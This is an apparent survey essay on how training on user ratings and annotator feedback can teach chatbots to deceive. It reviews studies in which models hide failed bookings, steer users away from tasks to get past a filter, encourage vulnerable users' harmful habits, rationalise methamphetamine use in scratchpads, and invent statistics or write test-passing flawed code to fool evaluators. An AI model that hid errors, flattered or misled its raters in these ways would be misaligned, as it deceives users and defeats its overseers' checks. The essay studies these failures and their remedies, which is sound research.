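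The behaviour also spread between settings. When the researchers tested each trained chatbot in the settings it had not trained on, the one trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings. It had learned to leave out the risks of smoking or gambling, but its training had included no failed bookings. Williams and colleagues describe this as a qualitative observation, and the chatbots did not carry their habits over in every case. Still, it means that a deployed model's false success reports could come from ratings on a different task, where misleading the user earned better ratings.

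### When only a few users are exploitable

In the booking setting, every simulated user rates a hidden failure highly. A similar assumption would be unrealistic for therapy, since many people who want help with a gambling habit would rather hear an uncomfortable truth than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. In the overspending conversations, for example, the rater was told that some users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while the others wanted it to tell them not to. The chatbot could read notes about each user's character, and users who wanted affirmation were described in the notes as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

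Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were exploitable, showed that it could identify them without notes saying they were gullible. In one, the only clue was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned this pattern faster than it had with the notes. In another, both kinds of user opened the conversation in exactly the same way, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their later messages. It made more mistakes here, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

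These results are about personal vulnerability, whereas a tool error that the chat window doesn't show affects every user. An independent, sceptical person may trust "your flight is booked" less than a gullible one does, but has no more evidence that it is false. So the chatbot doesn't need to identify vulnerable users, and a company could not fix the problem by ignoring their ratings.

A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its output, so Williams and colleagues expect that it could exploit only weaknesses that annotators share, such as missing information.

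In both cases, the chatbot's input contains a cue that misbehaviour will be rewarded. The cue is a line about the user's character in one case and an error message in the other. The 2% result suggests that a model can learn to act on such a cue even when it is rare. This is relevant because real booking tools work most of the time, but the booking experiment did not test a tool that fails only occasionally.

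### Safety data and a filter

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. The data came from two public collections, one from Anthropic and one called PKU SafeRLHF, in which people had judged which of two replies was better. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, probably because these collections teach a model how to respond to visibly dangerous or offensive requests, not ordinary ones such as a request for theatre tickets.

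The other remedy was a filter, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation before training and vetoed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving the filter a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried training on the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The filter often reduced harm, but no version clearly beat the others.

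The booking results are the most instructive because the filter, GPT-4o-mini, could read the tool calls and errors that the user could not. Its instructions included this fact and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Williams and colleagues had expected filtering to fail for bookings only if they withheld the tool calls from the filter. With the full record, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

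This probably happens because the filter only deletes conversations and cannot improve their ratings. It removes false confirmations from the good examples but leaves honest reports of the error in place. The rater still gives those reports low scores, so they can still end up among the bad examples. Training therefore continues to push the chatbot away from honesty and towards whatever scores well and gets past the judge.

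GPT-4o-mini may also have let the steering through because it was asked the wrong question. As a filter, it was asked whether the chatbot's responses were harmful, problematic or inappropriate. When the researchers used the same model to measure the steering, they asked it specifically whether the chatbot was nudging the user not to book. If those measurements are sound, the model could detect the behaviour when asked about it. But a developer can only ask about a behaviour they have already thought of, and this one appeared in response to the filter.

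Williams and colleagues say the change backfired, since users would probably discover a false booking eventually, whereas subtle steering is harder to detect. That is a fair worry for a company that wants to know what its product is doing, but the filtered chatbot may still be better for users. Missing a trip because of discouraging remarks about the weather is bad, but most people would prefer it to arriving at the airport without a booking.

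In the therapy and political settings, the filter failed in another way. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were much milder than the chatbot's average output, but the chatbot still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline conversations that GPT-4o-mini considered acceptable. Among these, somewhat more encouraging messages got better ratings, and the chatbot seems to have extended the pattern. If so, removing every clearly bad example is not enough when the remaining ratings still reward milder versions of the same behaviour.

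### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran three standard tests that a company might hope would catch a chatbot like this before release. The first uses 1,070 quiz questions to check whether the model's answers shift when the user suggests a right or wrong answer. The second uses 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions to check whether the model's comments are kinder when the user says they wrote or liked the piece. The third measures how often the model's completions of 400 unfinished sentences are toxic.

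Training on user feedback often did not change a chatbot's test scores, even when every simulated user was exploitable. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Safety data made things worse in one respect, because it improved the test scores of a therapy chatbot that was still doing harm.

These tests were unlikely to detect lies about bookings, because none of them includes a tool that fails, which is the situation in which the chatbot learned to lie. To detect such lies, a test would need to include a failure that the user can't see and compare the chatbot's message with what the tool returned. The researchers note that the therapy chatbot similarly misbehaves only in response to cues from its training. They found that an AI judge could spot the more blatant harms when it read conversations like those used in training, but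 only the developer has access to such conversations.

### What the chatbot writes when it reasons first

The chatbots answered directly during training. Afterwards, Williams and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning on a scratchpad that the user could not see, partly to test whether they would then identify their learned behaviour as harmful. The chatbots almost never identified it as harmful.

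The most extreme test used a therapy chatbot and an invented user who asked whether he should take methamphetamine. According to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill him. The chatbot advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. In a typical attempt, it reasoned that the doctors were wrong and that the drug would help the user. Its reasoning nearly always appealed to the user's welfare and seldom stated an aim of exploiting him. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. The training had rewarded only the chatbot's messages, but its reasoning changed too.

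A booking example shows the same thing on a smaller scale. A user wants to fly from San Francisco to Bali and is worried about the monkeys there, and the flight search returns an error. Before training, the chatbot notes the error in its scratchpad and plans to apologize. After training, it plans to praise the beaches and say nothing about the error, because mentioning it "is not helpful". The chatbot trained with the filter doesn't mention the error in its scratchpad, and plans to address the worry about monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations.

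The scratchpad also changed what the chatbot did. Without a scratchpad, the chatbot trained on unfiltered ratings typically pretended that the tool had worked and invented details. When it could reason in a scratchpad first, it stopped inventing details, which is an improvement, but it still did not tell the user about the error.

The Bali notes show that the chatbot could describe the error and plan around it, but they don't prove that it knew about the error and chose to hide it. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer. The chatbot may also have taken its wording from its instructions, which said that ticket information after an error is "not helpful" because it would be incorrect. In the scratchpad, the chatbot applies the same phrase to the error itself. The therapy prompt was also unusual, since it told the chatbot to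 keep asking why it wanted its goals until it reached the root of its motivation.

### How much depends on the simulated users

Williams and colleagues repeated the training on three sizes of Gemma-2, Google's family of open models, and harmful behaviour also rose substantially in all three, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. They tuned these runs less carefully than the original ones and expect more tuning would have strengthened the effect. All of these models are small and date from 2024, so the study is evidence about what this kind of training can do rather than how current assistants behave.

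A more serious limitation is that no real person rated anything. The researchers say that repeatedly deploying the chatbots and collecting ratings would have been very expensive, and possibly unethical. Instead, they used a small language model as the rater and instructed it that the user dislikes errors. The experiment therefore largely assumed that an honest report would get a low rating. It did test whether a chatbot that began by behaving well, and had instructions not to make up ticket details, would learn through training to get around that low rating.

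The assumption is plausible for false confirmations. With the payoffs from the previous section, a user who is more than about 63% sure that a "booked" message is true will prefer it to an admitted failure, even if they have no special dislike of errors. The assumption is less plausible for the steering. Someone who asks for a flight to Bali and gets a discussion of other destinations might well be annoyed, and a real user could give up on the conversation, whereas the simulated user stayed by default. Part of the steering may also come from the error messages. The researchers' template added an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, and a chatbot that follows this instruction while hiding the error can discuss little except alternatives.

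Two other choices made hiding failures easier to learn. The tool failed every time, so every conversation in a batch gave the model a chance to hide a failure. The rating also came straight after the message, and no simulated user came back to complain about a missing reservation. A deployed product would collect at least a few such complaints. The researchers say they meant only to show that the behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, and the study supports that claim. It can't be used to estimate how often thumbs-up data produces false reports in practice.

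### Thumbs-up data from real users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 is the best-documented case of thumbs-up data causing trouble in a real product. OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. According to the company, the update's changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up data, together weakened the influence of its primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

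OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report comparing the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up data, and it named other possible causes, including ChatGPT's memory of facts about its users. So thumbs-up data is a credible contributor, but nobody outside the company can say how much it contributed.

Before the launch, the company let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. It was thus checking the model with much the same kind of evidence that had helped to distort it. A similar trial would also miss false bookings, since users who believe they have a seat will rate the new version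 highly.

OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users look good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from a few days earlier, says that the update went wrong because the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that it will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help with failures that users eventually discover.

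Meta took a more cautious position based on its own data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. Meta also trained models to predict user actions, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart or a thumbs-up, or writing a complaint. In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation largely matched the annotators' judgments of which versions were better.

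Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, and they give four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and click it on the final, concrete answer. A model that predicts clicks therefore prefers long answers to questions.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when messages like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the predictor learns to favour flattery.
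- The balance of positive and negative clicks differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can do well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

The team also learned from a failed release, version 12. The reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, when successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with real users, a measure of how deeply people engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated very high scores as a warning sign, and now uses the click predictors only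 as one of several scores for choosing which generated replies to train on.

This view is more sceptical than that of Han and colleagues, also at Meta, who had trained a model directly on predicted heart reactions a year earlier. But not every bad habit comes from ratings. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis could not increase the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat model imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

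Both companies mainly dealt with flattery, wordiness and similar biases, in replies that users could read in full. Neither reports measuring whether click data also made a model more likely to claim work it had not done. The closest evidence is Meta's finding about clarifying questions. If users reward concrete final answers rather than anything else, a model trained to predict clicks would probably score "your flight is booked" above "the search failed, shall I try again?", even though no user has compared the two. This is an inference from a chat product built for entertainment, and it would need testing on an assistant that carries out tasks.

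### What users notice and AI judges miss

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give a reason for companies to keep listening to users rather than leave the rating to AI judges. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and kept only objections that would apply to anyone asking the same question. They then had two models revise each answer, once with the user's objection and once without it. A judge model that was given the objection assessed whether each revision had dealt with it.

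The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 89% of the problems when it was given the objection and 70% when it was not. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision written with the objection had solved the problem and asked a strong AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the objection. The judge chose the revision that had solved the problem in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. In the rest, it preferred the revision that had not or called a tie.

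The figures from real conversations need caution because people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions about whether a revision had solved the problem agreed with it only weakly (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A second experiment is more reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted four different errors, one at a time, in each of 500 good answers, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code, so they knew what needed fixing. Agreement with human checkers was 0.81. The judge still picked the correct revision only 54.6% of the time for the larger model, compared with 80.9% for the smaller one, whose remaining errors were presumably easier to spot. The judge seems to have trouble with the same errors that a model of similar ability cannot find by itself. Improvements in style also influenced its choices.

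Most of the feedback in this study described the error and often how to fix it, so it was far more detailed than a click. The researchers also tried telling the models only that an answer contained a problem, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. On a subset of the planted errors, this raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 59.5%, though it helped less than an explanation did. The models used this signal to revise a single answer and did not train on it, so it is unknown whether the benefit would carry over to training.

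Users have information that an AI judge may lack, such as what they meant by their question or whether the suggested code ran. But every user in the sample of real conversations had noticed something wrong, and the researchers had excluded positive feedback. A user who believes a false booking confirmation has no reason to object. In that case, the judge is better placed than the user to catch the failure, if it can read the tool's error and checks the chatbot's message against it.

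## Are paid raters who check the answers misled as well?

Williams and colleagues' simulated users had no way to check whether a booking existed. Companies also pay annotators to check answers, and these annotators may have the source material in front of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading people in this position. On both tasks, evaluators approved more of the model's wrong answers after training than before. Other researchers later found that in one of the tasks the reward model had never seen the evidence, which changes what the result means.

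### Two tasks with known answers

The researchers could check the answers in both tasks, so they could count how often people approved a wrong one. The first task uses QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 3,700 words. The model picks one of two answers and argues for it. The second uses APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem, 34 on average.

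Wen and colleagues started with two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained each to imitate sample answers, then trained it further with RLHF, and compared the versions before and after RLHF. They used three reward functions:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers to similar questions.
- In a second reading experiment, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.
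- For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming reward approximated the evaluators' verdicts well. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

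The main results came from human evaluators. For reading, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial round that removed those who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept ten of 20 students with Python experience. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

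The reading evaluators could see the whole passage but had only three minutes per question. Reading an average passage once takes about fifteen minutes at 250 words a minute. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups had access to the evidence, but the readers in particular had too little time to go through it.

### Approval rose and accuracy did not

RLHF barely changed the share of correct answers in any of the three experiments, but evaluators approved more of them.

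| Experiment | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate, which covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first experiment, evaluators judging the trained model were wrong more than half the time.

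These figures also give the two errors in Lang and colleagues' theorem: the share of answers that are wrong but accepted ($\bar{E}^{+}$) and the share that are correct but rejected ($\bar{E}^{-}$). Their sum is the rate of wrong verdicts, and $\bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$ is the approval rate minus the share of correct answers. If we treat the share of correct answers as unchanged, $\bar{E}^{+}$ rose by about 11 points in the first experiment, 8 in the second and 14 in the third. Approval also rose, so all three results meet the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the model before RLHF. In the first experiment, $\bar{E}^{-}$ also rose by about 5 points.

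Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the pattern. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort with the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

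The confidence ratings are harder to interpret. After training, readers approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while the programmers' additional approvals were mostly at 75%. But a programmer earned \$9 for a right verdict given with full confidence and \$1 for a wrong one, compared with \$4 and \$2 at 75%, so claiming full confidence paid more on average than claiming 75% for anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as probabilities.

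### How the wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it made up afterwards was more persuasive. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with a vague argument about publishers' savings. After RLHF, it defended the same answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, including a gain of \$1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics.

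Other arguments used real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, so checking the quotations against the passage did not expose the mistake. The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before RLHF, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily.

In programming, the evaluators' own tests stopped catching errors after the model was trained. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but every test evaluators wrote. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators who struggled to follow the code relied on their tests instead. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for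 first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The programming reward partly explains this. Training rewarded the model for passing two easy tests. The model never saw the evaluators' tests during training, but those were also easy, so a program with special handling for simple inputs can pass both sets without solving the general problem.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The share of correct answers rose, and evaluators' false positive rate increased much less than it had under the original rewards. They conclude that the imperfect reward had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. The comparison supports blaming the reward, but it doesn't show which imperfection was responsible, and the reward model in the reading task had a serious flaw.

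They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but the method did little better than chance. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. One possible reason for the difference is that the deliberately trained model had learned two distinct modes of behaviour, whereas this one may often have had no internal sign that its program was wrong.

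### The reward model had not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ran the original code as a first step toward extending the reading experiment. They reproduced its main training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which that team had not known.

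This led them to a line of code that cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama-2 can read only 4,096 tokens, but that is about eight times as many as the code kept. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the originals, and it classified 86% to 88% of the cut stories as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

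The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not even the shortened story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the text. The paper never discusses this omission, though an appendix table of training data lists the reward model's inputs without the story. Chandna and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say the paper does not mention it. The paper describes the training as a standard pipeline built on "innocuous practices".

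Because of the missing text, the reading model was bluffing rather than hiding a known failure. It usually had no way of knowing the answer, and the task required it to choose one and defend it rather than say it couldn't tell. The booking chatbot, by contrast, had the tool's error in its input and could have reported it. Steinhardt's calculation, in which a fairly small risk of detection makes honesty the better strategy, also assumes that an honest answer is available and scores well. A model that can only guess benefits from arguing more convincingly, even if raters catch many of its mistakes.

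The problem was milder in programming, where the experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have encouraged dense, harder-to-read code, and that missing instructions may have encouraged extra code for cases the description might have mentioned. But they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result.

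### Training with the whole story

To test their diagnosis, Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also told the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When both sides had the evidence, finding the right answer became a good way to earn reward.

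Several things had changed at once, so they ran another version that kept the newer model and the other changes but again cut the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the improvement required access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared even without that access.

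This second result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. If it had been, restoring the fault should have brought the hacking back. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too, but they did not test these separately. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than that of Wen and colleagues, who look for approval that rises out of proportion to accuracy. A model that is as accurate as before but argues more persuasively would count as reward hacking under Wen and colleagues' definition but not under the newer one.

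Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the model trained with the full stories would have fooled people less. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which strained an academic budget. They predict that the task-specific reward model has the same fault, because it was also trained without the story.

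They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and Carroll co-led the study in which chatbots learned to hide failed bookings. But they argue that the reading experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens when a company trains on annotators' ratings in the normal way.

### How much of the result survives

The original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately. People with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, so the team withheld the article from the reward model to imitate their situation. Earlier experiments had also used judges who could not read the full text. The team added that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that leading companies can probably afford to train on long texts but many others cannot. It still considers the misleading behaviour unintended because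 it had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

The last point seems right, since a flawed reward is not an instruction to deceive and nothing in the setup told the model to invent statistics. The comparison with hurried raters is less convincing. Someone with three minutes and the text can search for a quotation or read the paragraph around it, while a reward model without the text can do neither. The study's own evaluators show the difference. Before RLHF, they gave the right verdict in 57% to 59% of cases, which is poor but better than chance. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier experiments also had help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations.

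The human results are still valid measurements of the models that the team trained. In the reading task, a model learned to persuade a judge that had no access to the evidence, and its arguments also persuaded people who had the evidence but little time. This suggests that a company cannot rely on hurried spot checks to find the damage done by a reward model that lacks information. The results do not show what a model would learn from raters who have both the evidence and the time to use it.

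The programming result is stronger evidence about paid raters. Its reward imitated how the evaluators worked, and the evaluators could examine and run the whole program. No one has shown that correcting the cut inputs would remove the effect. But the result depends on ten evaluators and one small model from 2024, and the increase in the evaluators' error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reward was also an automatic test, so even here the model did not train directly on human ratings.

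An experiment would address the question more directly if it gave both the raters and the reward model the full text and varied only the raters' time.

### Later experiments with human raters

Later studies measure how well people judge AI output when they can look for evidence, but they do not compare a model before and after RLHF. Their results bear on how many rater mistakes training could exploit.

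*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked 475 people to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, using their own web searches. The raters checked about 25 sentences an hour and agreed with high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote among several raters raised this to 80.6%, which suggests that many of the mistakes were individual slips. An AI judge with a search engine agreed with the labels 87.7% of the time.

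The AI judge did much worse when it was unsure. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Having people rate only those sentences, and keeping the AI judge's ratings for the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the search results and quotations the AI judge had found, but not its conclusions.

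The kind of assistance raters saw made a large difference. When Jain and colleagues showed them the judge's verdict, explanation and confidence along with the evidence, the raters relied too much on the judge. Evidence alone helped when the judge was right and did no harm when it was wrong. For a rater reviewing a booking, the equivalent would be the airline's response or the tool's error message, without another model's opinion of it. As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful.

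People can also be misled when they are able to research an answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from a version of GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, and the same happened in a group that received research guidance from GPT-4 itself. In the booking example's terms, research raised $q$, the user's belief in the claim, even when the claim was false.

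In a separate experiment in the same paper, some participants received arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the model. This improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, though not overall. An opposing argument also helped in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. With a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly chosen side, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When two AI debaters argued opposite sides, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, much as the trained reading model did.

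*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain, with debate raising people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though they were still wrong about two times in five. It also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). The paper calls it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit the beliefs and biases of the people who judge them.

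Ratings may also be less stable than is assumed in training. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected reply. This suggests that asking raters to justify a verdict is a weak check on whether they examined the answer. It does not show that 91% of ratings are wrong, since people made their choices before the switch, and some may have noticed it and said nothing.

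Wu then trained reward models on data in which he had swapped some of the preferred and rejected replies. Swapping 10% at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart did far more damage than swapping the easiest 30%. Convincing wrong answers would presumably also cause rating errors in the hard cases rather than at random, but this experiment did not include a model that had learned to write such answers.

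## Does it help to collect the rating after the consequences are known?

Even careful raters cannot check consequences that have not happened yet. A customer who rates a shop's chatbot at the end of a conversation has not yet unpacked the television they bought, so their rating depends on how they expect it to turn out. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by recommending a better television or by making the customer more optimistic about a worse one.

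In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a team at Princeton proposed showing raters the consequences before asking for a rating. The team simulated the consequences instead of waiting for real ones. In its experiments, small models trained this way gave shoppers much better advice. The same method could discourage a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but only if the simulator has the information that a booking failed.

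### Foresight and hindsight value

The team splits an episode into a conversation and a period afterwards in which the user acts. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including everything they now believe. Let $s$ be the actual state of the world, such as the resolution of each television. $U(s,z)$ is the value the user can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. In slightly simplified notation, there are two ways to value the conversation:

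$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,U(s,z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s W(s)\,U(s,z)$$

Here $b(s \mid z)$ is the probability the user assigns to $s$ after the conversation, and $W(s)$ is the probability a simulator assigns to it. If the rater waits for the real outcome, the true state replaces $W$.

Both formulas have $z$ inside $U$, because the chatbot's advice affects what the user buys. Unlike the hindsight value, the foresight value also has $z$ inside $b$, so it also depends on how the advice affects what the user thinks the purchase is worth.

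Suppose a television with the right feature is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot has no information about one cheap set, and only a fifth of such sets have the feature. If it promises the feature anyway, the customer is 90% sure of getting it and buys the set. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The false promise therefore scores higher than the admission only under foresight. A more convincing promise would push the foresight value towards 1 and leave the hindsight value at −0.6.

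This can work even if the simulator is inaccurate. If it wrongly put the chance at 40%, the promise would still score −0.2. For the Princeton team, the important condition is that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot cannot raise its score by making those errors larger. When the simulator is a language model, developers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

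Even an independent simulator can reward the false promise. If it put the chance at 60%, the promise would score 0.2, and training would still favour the promise over the honest answer. The chatbot would still gain by making the promise, though not by being more persuasive than the sale requires.

The rater also remembers the conversation, and the team lets the rating reflect both the conversation and the outcome. Hindsight reduces the reward for raising false hopes, but it may not reduce the reward for flattery.

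### Training a shop's chatbot

In the main experiments, a customer chooses among three versions of a product, such as a television or a dishwasher, and needs one with a particular feature. The chatbot has a table that lists eight features of each item as present, absent or unspecified. The customer cannot see the table or, in some scenarios, the prices. The team built similar settings for choosing an online course and for choosing a restaurant, where the hidden features include how fresh the fish is.

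Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, if anything, and chose the store with the more satisfactory service. With immediate feedback, it compared the stores based on the conversations alone. With partial hindsight, it first learned part of the outcome, such as whether the item it bought met the requirement. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and tested the chatbots on 1,200 scenarios.

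Williams and colleagues told their simulated rater that users dislike errors. The Princeton team left this out of its comparison prompt and asked which store's service was more satisfactory. If the chatbot learns to make false claims in the Princeton experiment, the rater's instructions are less likely to be the reason.

The team measured the customer's satisfaction and the true utility of their decision, on a scale from −1 to 1. It trained the models with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps generating new replies and scoring them with a reward model. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also rescaled:

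| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot with the highest satisfaction served its customers worst. PPO with immediate feedback did significantly more harm than DPO, perhaps because PPO keeps generating new replies and so has more chances to find one that the reward model scores too highly.

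Hindsight made the average utility positive with both methods. In the last row, the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter one. Its simulations were less accurate, but most of the benefit remained, as expected from the argument about independent errors.

The team describes satisfaction after hindsight training as high, but with PPO it fell from 0.97 to 0.41. A company that tracked only satisfaction would mistake the better chatbot for a failure. The gap between satisfaction and utility shrank from 1.68 to 0.23, more because utility rose than because satisfaction fell.

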